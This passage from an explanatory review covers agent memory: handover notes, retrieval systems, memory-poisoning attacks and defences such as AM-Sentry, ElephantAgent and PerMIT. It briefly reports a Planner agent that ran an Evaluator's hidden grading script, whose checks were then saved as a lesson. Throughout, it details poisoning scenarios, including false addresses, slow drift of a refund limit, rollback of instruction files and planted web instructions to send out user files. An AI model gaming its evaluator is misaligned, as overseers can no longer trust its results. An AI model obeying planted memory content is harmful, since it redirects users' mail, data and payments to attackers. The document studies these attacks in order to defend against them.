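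The savings in cost and cycles are stronger evidence than the coverage figures, because each run measured coverage against its own estimate of the total. Sonnet's estimates without notes ranged from 320 to 411 cards, compared with 265 to 303 for Opus, largely because Sonnet failed to remove duplicates. Three of the later runs with notes estimated exactly 266. Xie presents these as independent estimates, but the last run cited earlier runs' notes to support the number, so the agents may have been repeating an answer from the notes.

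The six Opus runs that produced the notes cost about $30 in total. The notes saved $4.27 per Sonnet run, so it would take eight Sonnet runs to recover that cost if the Opus runs had served no other purpose.

Notes helped less on the mathematics tasks. On one problem, Sonnet already scored 100 per cent without them, and the notes only reduced the Planner's timeouts from eight to one. On a much harder problem, they reduced the runs that produced nothing from two out of six to one, but the average score of the other runs fell from 97.5 to 89.9 per cent.

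Xie argues that the notes kept simpler attempts from failing, which lowered the average. That can't be the whole explanation, because only one more run survived. Even without the lowest score, 71.5 per cent, the other four average about 94.5 per cent. With so few runs, the difference could also be chance.

Notes also carried a bad lesson into later runs. During development, a Planner found and ran the Evaluator's hidden script, and the system saved what the script checked for as a legitimate lesson. Xie excluded the affected runs from the results and moved the two agents' files into separate directories.

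The experiment measured the value of notes carried between runs, so it doesn't show what an agent gains from an uninterrupted context. Forage V2 keeps each agent's context from one cycle to the next, but Xie did not test clearing it. The eight-cycle limit exists partly because performance declines as the context fills up. The Sonnet runs with notes are therefore closer to a reset followed by a good handover than to one long session.

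### Finding the right history with Memorix

A handover works only if the next agent receives the right notes, and finding them in a shared memory with hundreds of records takes extra work. The three retrieval systems mentioned in the first section sometimes missed relevant records on the first attempt. Zhang and colleagues found that agents had to search again at least once in 8 to 27 per cent of tasks, depending on the system, and some never received the record they needed.

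In their own system, Memorix, an agent selects the stored files that suit the project before any task begins and saves the selection as a fixed list of exact file versions. Links to those files then appear in the project's directory, where later agents can open them with ordinary file tools. When a source file changes, Memorix marks the selection as out of date, and the user decides whether to rebuild it. The user can also return to an earlier selection.

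The researchers compared Memorix with the three retrieval systems and with an agent that had no memory. The test had 99 coding tasks from 12 projects, with records of 300 earlier tasks available as history. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Memory system | Tasks solved | Cost of building the memory | Total cost per task | Total cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | – | $0.089 | $0.20 |
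| Mem0 | 50.5% | $39.30 | $0.498 | $0.99 |
| OpenViking | 57.6% | $77.70 | $0.877 | $1.52 |
| MemOS | 59.6% | $973.00 | $9.94 | $16.68 |
| Memorix | 64.6% | $1.66 | $0.099 | $0.15 |

The last column is the researchers' cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved. Every memory system solved more tasks than the agent without memory, but only Memorix lowered the cost per solved task. The others cost more mainly because they processed all the past records in detail before the first task. With more than 99 tasks, that processing would add less to the cost of each task.

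Memorix also saved some time. The median task took 3.76 minutes with Memorix and 4.43 minutes without memory. It took longer with OpenViking (4.62 minutes) and Mem0 (4.96 minutes), because retrieval took more time than the history saved. Memorix saved more time on slow tasks. With it, 95 per cent of tasks finished within 11.2 minutes, compared with 17.6 minutes without memory.

The benefit of memory varied greatly between projects. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the share of tasks solved rose from 19.2 per cent without memory to 57.7 per cent with Memorix. In Matplotlib, the share was 75.0 per cent both without memory and with Memorix, although OpenViking and MemOS reached 83.3 per cent.

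The researchers tested their own system on tasks that the benchmark's developers had chosen for their relation to earlier tasks. An average task in an ordinary project would probably gain less from memory. Zhang and colleagues also accept that selecting material in advance suits steady projects better than open-ended searches across many repositories, where the useful history keeps changing.

Choosing the correct version of a document is part of the same problem. On the 212 Matplotlib and Torch tasks from the first section, Memorix supplied only the correct version every time, and the agent passed 68.4 per cent. With Mem0, the next best system, the agent passed 60.4 per cent, and every retrieval mixed the correct version with others. MemOS supplied only wrong versions in 82.5 per cent of tasks. Memorix had an advantage in this comparison because an agent chose its documentation before each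 task, standing in for a user who had prepared the project. The other systems made a single automatic search.

### Which tasks lose most from a reset

A reset does the most damage when a task depends on details that exist only in the earlier conversation. An agent can reopen a project file or check a calendar again, but it can't look up a date that the user mentioned once in conversation. Resets are especially likely to affect questions about the order of events and requests that depend on a recent change, such as an extra yoga class. When a user needs exact details like these, extracted facts are a poor substitute for the original text.

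Tasks that combine several earlier results are also at risk. To book a hotel near a meeting, for example, an agent needs the address from one search and the dates from another. If it recalls only one, it may make a plausible but wrong booking. The two-tool results on API-Bank are consistent with this problem, but the results with three or more tools are better, so the evidence is mixed.

On long projects, a reset agent instead loses what it learned from earlier tasks. A coding agent that returns to SymPy can read the code again, but without a record of that work it has to rediscover how to solve similar problems. A research agent that returns to an unreliable website faces the same difficulty. Good notes can recover much of this loss, as they did for Sonnet, if the project stays similar enough for old lessons to apply.

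Resetting does the least harm when requests are self-contained. In Huang and colleagues' tests, models answered these about as well without their own past replies. For a user who asks for a translation, then a recipe, then help with a spreadsheet, the earlier answers are mostly extra text to pay for. Resetting also does little harm on tasks the model can already do well, such as the easier mathematics problem in Forage V2.

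## Screening, expiring and deleting stored entries

When a reset would discard too much information that a task needs, the developer can keep persistent memory and control what goes into it and how long it stays. The system can check an entry before saving it, hold it for review, let it expire, check it again at retrieval, or delete it after something has gone wrong. All of these controls have to separate harmful entries from useful ones, which often can't be done from an entry's text alone.

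### What AM-Sentry checks

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a defence called AM-Sentry on office assistants that read the user's email and calendar invitations. The attacker in their tests can send the user messages but cannot access the assistant or its memory store. In one example, an email falsely says that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

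AM-Sentry combines a policy for saving entries with a screen for retrieving them. The developer chooses one of three policies, all of which use a language model as a judge. Under the loosest, the judge decides only whether an entry is likely to be useful. Under the middle policy, it scores four properties from 0 to 1, and ordinary code applies two formulas:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

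vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The system saves an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1 for the user's own statement, 0.8 for an internal message, 0.5 for a client's message, 0.2 for an untrusted message and 0 for an unknown source.

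An instruction from an untrusted sender therefore has a vulnerability of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, which is too high. The same instruction from a client scores 0.5 and passes. A fact scores 0 whoever sent it, so only the usefulness test can reject a false one. A new address from an untrusted sender scores 0.08. If the judge considers the address essential, the address has a usefulness of at least 0.6, and the system saves it even with a trust score of 0.

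The strictest policy uses a checklist of seven items on which higher scores are safer. The system rejects an entry outright if it scores below 0.6 on the first item, which is whether the entry could cause harm. Otherwise it calculates:

final score = 0.6 × C + 0.4 × N

C is the average score for sensitivity and source trust, and N is the average for the other four items, which cover contradictions with other memories, instructions, verifiability and future use. The system rejects anything below 0.4. If an entry passes, a second judge checks the scores and source details for signs that planted text manipulated the first judge.

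If the false address gets 0 for source trust, contradiction and verifiability, and 1 for the other items in the formula, its final score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is enough to pass. Stopping it depends mainly on the first judge detecting that a changed address could redirect email.

At retrieval, another judge compares each entry with the user's current request. It drops entries that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or contain unverifiable claims from an untrusted outside source. It also drops entries containing instructions, unless they come from a trusted source.

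### How far attacks fell

Torres and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which an attacker tried to mislead the assistant, obtain private information, receive secret copies of messages or make the assistant exceed its authority. They tested five memory systems on four models each: A-Mem, Mem0, Letta, MemoryOS and ExpeL, which stores past attempts at tasks as examples. Every assistant first processed 32 harmless emails and calendar events from a simulated working week. They repeated each scenario five times.

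Each attack had two versions, one written as commands and one that politely described a false situation. The results below are for the polite version, which was harder to detect.

| Write policy | Share of planted entries saved |
|---|---|
| None | 98% on average |
| Usefulness only | About 97% with GPT-5.4-mini, 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, nearly all with Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| Four scores | 71% at best with GPT-5.4-mini, 70–84% with Gemini, little change with DeepSeek |
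| Seven-item checklist | 15% on average with those three models, 77% with Llama 3.1 8B |

Without defences, planted entries changed the assistant's behaviour about 60 per cent of the time. With the checklist and the retrieval screen together, attacks succeeded in fewer than 12 per cent of cases on average with the three stronger models and 20 per cent with Llama. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the 60 per cent appears to count only entries the assistant had retrieved, while the later figures cover the whole attack. The screen helped most where the write policy was weak. It made up for much of Llama's trouble with the checklist, and with the screen on, the two looser policies performed about equally.

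Torres and colleagues say the strictest version blocks the attack almost completely with most models, but 12 per cent is about one attack in eight. They chose the weights in the formulas by intuition and tested the defence only against attackers who didn't know about it. An attacker who knew the checklist could write messages designed to pass it.

A write policy also protects only the channels it covers. Dash and colleagues identified four channels through which content reaches an agent's memory, and a developer would have to check all of them. According to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks used indirect prompt injection to insert instructions into an Amazon Bedrock agent's session summaries, which carried them into later sessions.

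### Useful notes and plausible lies

To check whether the defence harmed normal use, Torres and colleagues tested whether the assistants could still recall events from the simulated week and use them in tasks. Some events had changed during the week, such as a client demonstration that was postponed. They report detailed results for A-Mem. Its F1 score, which measures how closely answers match the reference answers, stayed about the same with DeepSeek and fell by 0.01 to 0.04 with the other models under the checklist or the retrieval screen. With GPT-5.4-mini, the assistant generally chose the right tool more often as the policy became stricter. Llama lost accuracy even with the loosest policy because it rejected useful entries along with harmful ones. ExpeL also tended to do worse under stricter policies.

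These scores don't measure how many legitimate entries the filters rejected. An assistant can lose a note and still answer correctly if another note contains the same information, or if no question depends on it. The five ordinary messages that Torres and colleagues published as examples all came from coworkers' addresses, which count as trusted under the checklist. A real client announcing a new email address would be a harder test, because the message comes from outside, contradicts an existing entry and could redirect email.

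A genuine change of address and a false one can be worded identically, so a filter that reads only the text has to accept both or reject both. In Torres and colleagues' tests, PromptArmor, running on ChatGPT, caught 85 per cent of the messages that gave orders but only 6 per cent of the polite ones, while DataFilter caught none of either kind. To verify the address, someone has to check outside the message, for example by calling the colleague on a number they already have.

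Rejecting too many entries can also weaken the agent's defences, because genuine records can make planted ones less effective. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studies a hospital agent with a single memory shared by staff. The attacker used ordinary requests to plant notes that redirected questions about one patient to another patient's records. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time when the memory was otherwise empty, but 7 per cent when it already held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 53 per cent to zero.

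The genuine records competed with the planted notes at retrieval and gave the model correct examples to follow. When the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three, it picked up more planted notes, and the attack succeeded 38 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 27 per cent with Llama. The experiment used one pair of patients, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But a filter that discards genuine records could remove those that protect the agent.

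### Risk scores and quarantine

Quarantine is a compromise between saving an entry and rejecting it. The system stores the entry but keeps it out of every context until someone has checked it. This delays a genuine update, such as a change of address, but doesn't discard it.

The security company Forcepoint has proposed a risk score for deciding which entries to hold. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, by Faizan, describes a check between extracting a memory and storing it. Each entry includes its source, its date and whether the user has confirmed it. The system adds points for warning signs.

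| Warning sign | Points |
|---|---|
| Wording that tells the agent to remember something or treat it as a default | 30 |
| A contact, supplier or web domain that the organisation hasn't dealt with before | 30 |
| A contradiction with an existing entry | 40 |
| A change to sensitive information, such as bank details or emergency contacts | 20 |
| An unreliable source | Not specified |

Depending on the score, the system rejects the entry, quarantines it, asks the user to confirm it or marks it as untrusted. If the entry contradicts a stored one, the system always asks for confirmation, so the new entry can't silently replace the old one. Scoring can also flag a false claim that a detector looking only for instructions would miss, if the claim names an unfamiliar supplier or contradicts what the agent has already stored.

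This is a vendor's proposal, and Forcepoint has published no error rates for it. The accompanying code is a simplified demonstration with different rules. It adds 25 points if the user hasn't confirmed an entry and 25 for each of four groups of words or patterns that the entry matches, then blocks anything with 50 points or more. An unconfirmed note that the support desk closes at five would score 50 and be blocked, because it contains the word "support". The demonstration scores entries only at retrieval, after it has saved them.

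Error rates matter because most new entries are harmless. Suppose an organisation's agents produce 10,000 entries, of which 10 are poisoned, and a filter catches 9 of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would hold about 509 entries for review, about 500 of them harmless. Users who have to approve that many may stop reading them. They may also be unable to tell whether an entry is true. For example, an employee asked to confirm a supplier's new bank details might have seen only the false email that the entry came from.

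Sunil and colleagues tested a similar defence with 101 poisoned requests. It gave each entry a trust score from 0 to 1 and saved only those with high scores. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 entries that reached the scoring stage, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. Gemini-2.0-Flash accepted 82 of 151 entries, all with perfect scores, although 54 were poisoned. The scoring even included a comparison with the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital agent wouldn't have.

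TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* raises a further objection to Forcepoint's plan. Scoring makes poisoning harder, but the agent still treats whatever gets through as its own experience. For example, any later check that relied on the scores would also have approved the 54 entries with perfect scores.

### Letting entries expire

Sunil and colleagues also lowered each entry's trust score as it aged and stopped using the entry once its score fell below a threshold. They expected poisoned entries to lose influence over time, but their experiments provide no evidence of this. GPT-4o-mini had saved nothing that could expire. For Gemini, a simulated check at a threshold of 0.5 removed none of the 82 saved entries.

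An entry's age is weak evidence of whether it is true. Suppose each entry's trust score halves every 30 days and the system stops using entries that fall below 0.5. A poisoned entry that starts at 1.0 stays in use for 30 days, while a genuine one that starts at 0.8 lasts only about 20. Yang and colleagues describe how planted content becomes part of a session's record, which the system can save to memory and retrieve later. If a later session repeats the false claim and the system saves it again with a new date, the claim can also outlast the original entry.

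Expiry is better suited to information that is true for a limited time. In one email from the simulated working week, a daily meeting had moved because its usual room was out of use until the end of the month. A note about the move could expire then, but a hospital agent shouldn't forget a patient's allergy just because nobody has mentioned it for a year.

Instead of deleting old entries, a system can delete those that have led to bad results. The tests of stored examples described earlier showed that this helps when the system knows the correct answers but can lower accuracy when a language model has to judge the results.

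### Testing what a retrieved entry causes

A check at retrieval can use the user's current request, which wasn't available when the system saved the entry. AM-Sentry's screen uses the request but still judges the entry by its text and source. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a way to test what each entry causes the agent to do.

In one example, an agent retrieves several memories and is about to send a payment to an attacker. A filter that reads the text would flag a harmless memory that looks suspicious and miss an ordinary-looking one that contains the attacker's payment address. If the system instead removes the memories one at a time and reruns the task, the payment changes only when it removes the memory with the attacker's address.

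This test requires one rerun for each retrieved memory, so an agent that retrieves ten memories would have to generate its actions and have them evaluated ten more times. The reruns would also need a sandbox so that they didn't send real payments. Removing entries one at a time can fail if two of them contain the same false address, because the agent can still use the other. To find both, the system would have to test combinations of entries, which would take even more reruns.

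### Changes too slow for a single check

Some attacks make no single change large enough to stand out. A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. In an article republished by Stuff, the Regina researcher describes the four types they studied: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, slow drift, and backdoors that wait for a trigger. Slow drift and backdoors could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

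Suppose an agent has a stored rule that refunds above £100 need a manager's approval, and an attacker repeatedly gets the agent to raise the limit by 10 per cent. A check that compares each new limit with the previous one would find only small changes, even though the limit reaches about £985 after 24 increases. Comparing the current limit with the original £100 would expose the problem early, but only if the system had kept the original.

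A backdoor, like the sleeper memories described earlier, may have no effect until a particular request arrives, so a test that ends before then will miss it. The researchers also found that an agent's behaviour could become more suspicious and then less so before an attack took effect. Monitoring that stops once the agent appears to have recovered could therefore miss the attack.

*ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* reports on a study in *IEEE Access* that recommends evaluating the whole sequence of interactions. The article describes this as a method for testing agents and doesn't say what share of attacks it would catch. Because the study simulated the attacks, it can't show how common they are in practice.

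*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to monitor a sequence of actions. Its detector looks for patterns such as an agent reading its memory and then sending a message. Within poisoned sessions, it distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But an agent that looks up a client's address before writing to them produces the same pattern. In tests with 13 models, the detector wrongly flagged 24.7 to 57.6 per cent of such harmless actions.

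The detector also misses memories that the harness adds to the context automatically, because automatic retrieval leaves no tool call in the record. Developers can fix this by logging it, but the logs wouldn't reduce the false alarms.

### Deleting an entry and everything derived from it

After an incident, deleting the poisoned entry may not be enough. Yang and colleagues describe how memory develops from one session to the next with two functions:

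Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ is the contents of memory after session t, and τₜ is the full record of that session. U is the process that saves τₜ to memory, including extracting facts and merging entries. At the start of a session, ρ retrieves the entries cₜ that match the user's request xₜ. These entries influence the agent's actions, which become part of τₜ, and U then saves them to memory.

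Suppose an email in session 5 plants false bank details for a supplier in an agent's memory. In session 9 the agent retrieves them and pays an invoice, and the memory system saves a record of the payment. In session 12 it merges several records into a summary of the supplier. If an administrator then deletes the entry from session 5, the false details remain in the payment record and the summary. Ding and colleagues warn that nothing in a typical LLM agent prevents a deleted record from surviving in material derived from it. They describe deletion in these systems as changing what the agent retrieves rather than truly erasing the information.

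One way to repair the memory is to trace every entry that came from the poisoned one. To allow this, the system must have recorded which earlier entries it used each time it wrote a new one. The administrator can delete the payment record, but deleting the whole summary would also lose the supplier's correct phone number and delivery times. The system would have to rebuild the summary from the remaining records, which is possible only if it kept them.

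The other way is a rollback, which restores a copy of the memory from before the attack. Restoring M₄ removes the false bank details and everything derived from them, but also every useful entry from the next eight sessions. Processing the records of those sessions again could recover some of those entries, but the record of session 9 contains the false details and would put them back. The administrator therefore needs to know which sessions retrieved the planted entry or one of its copies, so a rollback that preserves later work depends on much the same records as tracing does.

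Torres and colleagues restored a clean copy of memory before each attack scenario, which was easy because they knew when they had planted each entry. An organisation that discovers a false bank account in memory months later may not know which session introduced it, or may no longer have a copy from before that session.

There is little evidence on how well rollback works in practice. In their survey of 435 works, Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the cycle of writing, using and repairing an agent's stored state. They proposed a test that scores how well agents change and recover their state, and a small pilot showed that existing memory software doesn't expose some of the necessary records.

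They also warn that attackers could exploit rollback. For example, if a user has withdrawn an agent's permission to make payments, restoring an older copy of the agent's state could bring that permission back. An attacker who can trigger a rollback might then regain that access.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers can't secure memory by adding checks only when the agent retrieves or acts on it. From the moment an entry is saved, the system has to record where it came from, keep earlier versions and apply rules for how long to retain it. If the system never recorded that the supplier summary used the false email, an administrator would have to search for the bank details by hand and might miss entries that paraphrased the claim.

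## Memory interfaces that enforce origin and integrity

The filters in the previous section mostly rely on an entry's wording and apparent source, so a false change of address can get through if it reads like a genuine one. Another option is to restrict an agent's memory access to a fixed set of operations, such as saving, searching and deleting. Ordinary software can then check every call and refuse those that break a rule. These checks still apply even if a hostile web page misleads the model.

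A memory interface can require every operation to be complete and permitted, detect changes to storage that the agent didn't make, or limit what untrusted content can influence. Achieving one of these aims doesn't achieve the others. For example, an agent can save a false note in the correct format, and the note can stay in storage unaltered for months.

### Well-formed operations: Text2Mem

*Text2Mem* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a language of twelve memory operations. Encode saves a new entry. Update, Label, Promote, Demote, Merge, Split, Delete, Lock and Expire change existing entries, and Retrieve and Summarize read them. Memory products such as Mem0 and Letta could already save, delete and retrieve entries, but according to the paper's comparison, they had no operation for locking an entry or setting an expiry date.

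A language model translates the user's request into a record with five fields: the stage (encoding, storage or retrieval), the operation, the entries it applies to, the operation's settings, and details such as who asked and when. A validator checks the record against the rules. A parser then converts the record's values into exact types, such as a start and end date, and an adapter turns the result into database commands or calls to an existing memory product.

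The rules help when a request is vague. If a user says "get rid of old notes", an agent might delete far more than the user meant. Text2Mem requires any change that selects entries by search to include a maximum number of entries. A change to the whole memory needs either confirmation or a trial run. The validator also blocks permanent deletion of locked entries and updates to expired ones.

The validator cannot check whether a request was translated correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a user would rather not discuss lunch for now, and Text2Mem lowers the priority of every entry tagged "lunch" instead of deleting the entries. The validator can confirm that this Demote operation is complete, but not that it's what the user wanted.

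A valid operation can also store a falsehood. The false refund note from earlier would pass, because Encode mainly requires some content to save. The paper's planned benchmark wouldn't detect the false note either, since its check for a successful Encode is that the number of records has risen by one. Locking could even help the attacker, because if the agent locked the false note, an administrator would have to unlock it before deleting it permanently.

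### Unaltered storage: ElephantAgent

Someone with access to the computer can bypass these operations and edit the memory files directly, as MemoryTrap's script did. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANTAGENT*, check before each query that the agent's memory is exactly as the agent last left it. They protect the descriptions of its tools, its standing instructions, the conversation transcript and selected files such as its notes. A hash function H converts all of this content, C, into a short digest:

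h = H(C)

Changing a single character of C changes the digest, and it is computationally infeasible to find different content with the same digest.

The user approves the starting content, and a program called the Context Guard records its digest in a ledger on separate machines. Before each query, the guard recomputes the digest from the local content and asks the ledger for the latest recorded digest. The request includes a new random number, which the ledger signs together with its answer so that an attacker can't reuse an old answer. If the digests differ, the guard blocks the query before it reaches the model.

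After the query, the guard computes the new content, adds its digest to the ledger and only then updates the local files. A user who edits an instruction file by hand must approve that exact change before the agent continues.

The ledger has to be on other machines because an attacker may restore an old copy of the memory. In one test, an organisation's instruction file authorised an outside company to review code, and a later version restricted confidential code to an internal service. The attacker restored the earlier version, and the user then asked the agent to send confidential code to the authorised reviewer.

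Without protection, the agent sent the code to the outside company in all 10 trials. Five other defences also failed, four of them in every trial and the fifth in 7 of 10. The old file contained nothing malicious for a content filter to find, and its signatures were still valid. ElephantAgent stopped the attack every time, because the old file's digest no longer matched the ledger. It also stopped all 10 attacks in which a tool's provider changed the tool's description after the user had approved it.

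The agent, the guard and the ledger all run on hardware that prevents even the computer's operator from reading or changing a running program's memory. This kind of hardware also lets the guard verify that it is communicating with the genuine ledger program. It doesn't protect files on the disk, so an attacker can still delete them. The agent will then stop working until the user approves its local content again, and a user in a hurry might approve polluted files.

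The protection added little time. On five coding tasks, with 10 trials each, total time rose by 3 to 8 per cent, or by 2 to 7 per cent after Jin and colleagues removed variation in the model's response time. The guard and ledger added 0.6 to 1.0 seconds per trial. The delay grows with the amount of protected content because the guard reprocesses all of it each time. In a separate test, each step took 45 milliseconds with 733 kilobytes of content and 97 milliseconds with 2,911 kilobytes, compared with 22 to 23 milliseconds without protection.

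ElephantAgent doesn't stop a harmful write that the agent makes through an authorised step. The researchers tested this with a software advisory that contained a planted instruction. The agent read the advisory through an ordinary tool call, and the guard added the new state, including the instruction, to the ledger. Later checks would pass because the memory was exactly as the agent had left it. An attacker can also use a workspace file that the digest doesn't cover. The researchers altered such a file in 10 trials, and each time every check passed and the agent then read the planted text.

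The ledger makes recovery easier. GPT-6 Astra examined the verified history of 10 infected sessions and correctly identified the source step in each. It flagged none of 10 clean sessions. The user could then restore the previous state in about 1.8 seconds. This is some evidence that rollback can work, but each session had only five recorded steps, and finding the source would be harder after months of use.

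### Limits on influence: PerMIT

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) hides outside content from the planning model, which chooses the agent's next step and requests tool calls. A second model, the quarantined reader, searches untrusted memory but can't call tools.

Each stored entry is labeled as typed by the user, confirmed by the user, written by the planning model, or untrusted. All tool results, including error messages, and anything the user pastes in count as untrusted. The planning model has seven memory operations.

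| Operation | What it does | What the planning model gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Saves a note by the planning model | An acknowledgement |
| Recall | Opens an entry | The text if it is trusted, otherwise a handle |
| Fill | Asks the reader to search untrusted memory | A handle |
| Crystallize | Asks the reader for a summary, which stays untrusted | A handle |
| Display | Shows content to the user | An acknowledgement |
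| Confirm | Asks for approval of exact content for one tool | Accept or reject |
| Evict | Deletes an entry | An acknowledgement |

A handle is a reference that reveals nothing about the content behind it. A search that finds nothing returns the same handle as a successful one, so the attacker can't tell from the handle whether the search found anything.

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a dentist. One web page it finds contains a planted instruction to send the user's saved files to an attacker. The harness stores the page as untrusted and tells the planning model only that the search has finished. The planning model then uses Crystallize to save notes about the dentist. The reader's summary might repeat the planted instruction, but the summary is also untrusted, and the planning model receives only a handle to it.

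In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to their sister and types her address. The planning model uses Fill to search for the number and gets another handle. It then calls the email tool with the sister's address and the handle. The address passes because the user typed it, but the handle triggers Confirm, which shows the user the exact text the email would contain, its source, and the original request.

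The user can accept the message if the text is the dentist's number, or reject it if the reader picked out the planted instruction. If the user accepts, the harness sends the email and saves a confirmed copy of the number for use with the email tool. The original page stays untrusted, so if the planning model later uses Recall on it, the model gets a handle, whereas Recall on the confirmed number returns the text. The planning model can read the notes it saves with Write, but those notes can't authorise a sensitive action. Display shows content to the user without approving it, and Evict deletes an entry without revealing its text.

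The planning model cannot read untrusted text directly because no operation can return it. Such text can reach the planning model only through approval, which creates a new, trusted copy. A planted instruction may mislead the reader, but the planning model receives only a handle to the reader's output.

### What the proofs guarantee

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems. The first, Action Integrity, states that every value reaching a tool the developer has classed as sensitive is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user approved for that tool. This holds whatever the attacker does and however the two models behave.

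The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂. They start with the same trusted content and receive the same typed requests, with the same timing and random choices, but their untrusted content can differ completely. DT is the full record of what the system displayed and what the user decided, and B is the planning model's behaviour:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂)

The planning model behaves the same way whenever the displays and decisions are the same, so untrusted content can influence it only through what appears in the display record. An attacker can still try to make the displayed content persuasive.

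The researchers used Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check both theorems for a single user. The theorems assume that labels show the true source, stored entries never change and the display is accurate. Action Integrity also assumes that the user intends every approval, which may be false if a language model makes the decisions or the user clicks "accept" without reading. The researchers proved some extensions only on paper, including the rules for sharing memory. They provide the Lean files only on request until publication.

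The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the interface, and a real program may not match it. Jiang and colleagues found such a mismatch in another defence, meant to block outgoing email once an agent had read untrusted content. The email search tool recorded the untrusted content in one place, but the outgoing check looked in another. With the model GLM-5, 2 of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two memory configurations, though the policy should have prevented them.

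### What confirmation costs

The researchers tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants an email meant to make an agent send them private data in a later session. They also measured usefulness as the average score on seven kinds of legitimate task. The table compares PerMIT with an undefended agent that uses ordinary retrieval (RAG). In one PerMIT setting, a simulated user always made the right decision. In the other, the agent's own model approved or rejected each request. No attack succeeded in either setting.

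| Model | Attacks that succeeded, RAG | Usefulness, RAG | Usefulness, perfect decisions | Usefulness, model decides | Legitimate requests the model rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 86% | 97% | 93% | 13% |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 73% | 93% | 88% | 9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 68% | 91% | 91% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 99% | 89% | 83% | 14% |

The security result is strongest for Kimi, because Claude resisted every attack even without a defence. The percentages suggest about 20 attacks per model, so a success rate of several per cent could have gone unnoticed. Hiding the content seems to help even when the system approves every request. In that case, attacks succeeded 10 per cent of the time with Kimi and GLM-5 and never with the other two models.

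PerMIT made three of the models more useful, probably because its reader searches memory better than ordinary retrieval does, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test the reader separately. GPT-5.4 already did almost perfectly with ordinary retrieval, so its results may better show how much PerMIT reduces usefulness. Its usefulness fell by 10 percentage points with perfect approval decisions and by 16 when it made the decisions itself. Using a small model for approvals could be worse. One small model rejected 32 per cent of legitimate requests, and Kimi's usefulness fell to 71 per cent.

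In tests with three of the models, agents made 0.8 to 1.04 approval requests per legitimate task. Nobody measured how much time a person would need to handle them.

Approval also doesn't make information true. PerMIT uses "trusted" to mean that the user typed or approved something, not that it is correct.

Users may also approve more than they realise. PerMIT ties each approval to an exact value and a particular tool, but not to a purpose, recipient or date. If a user lets the agent email an account number to their accountant, and later approves a stranger's address for a different email, the rules would allow the agent to email the account number to the stranger. The agent can also include approved text, without asking again, in calls to tools that the developer hasn't classed as sensitive.

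Louck's TMA-NM, which Jiang and colleagues compare with PerMIT, requires new approval for each specific action. This avoids reusing an approval in the wrong situation, but the user has to approve more often. TMA-NM also lets untrusted memory influence the agent's answers, while PerMIT prevents this until someone approves the content.

### Sharing approved entries

PerMIT can reduce the number of approvals by letting users share them. In the main configuration, an entry becomes available to everyone without further checks after 10 approvals. If someone rejects it, other users vote on it as they encounter it, and it needs 20 approvals out of at most 31 votes to continue.

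The researchers calculated an upper limit on the chance that a poisoned entry gets through in one attempt. They assumed that each honest reviewer catches it 60 per cent of the time and that the attacker controls two of the reviewers. The entry needs at least eight mistaken approvals from honest reviewers, which has a probability of at most 0.4⁸, or about 0.07 per cent. The panel contributes at most another 0.83 percentage points, which brings the limit to about 0.9 per cent.

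Requiring more than 10 approvals would lower only the first part, so better reviewers would help more. The risk also rises if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if they all use the same model.

In a simulation with 120 users, sharing reduced the number of approvals per user by about 2.4, or 38 per cent. The researchers also had up to 90 agents build shared notes on telecom support, and none of 12 planted entries became available to everyone. But the approval process also kept out useful notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65 with no shared notes, 0.80 with the 48 that passed and 0.88 with all 71. The other two models also did slightly better with all the notes than with only the approved ones, though the researchers didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant.

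### Tracking derived entries with MemLineage

PerMIT labels summaries of untrusted content as untrusted, but the label doesn't identify every earlier entry that contributed to a summary. According to Jin and colleagues, Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage signs each entry, tracks which entries it came from, and uses this history to decide whether to allow a sensitive action. When SEAGENT's SEMemory restores selected history, it also restores the record of where the information has travelled.

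With such a record, the administrator in the previous section could trace the false email to the supplier summary, and the system could block a payment to the account listed there. Tracking wouldn't show that the email was false, so someone would still have to discover that or decide not to trust its source.

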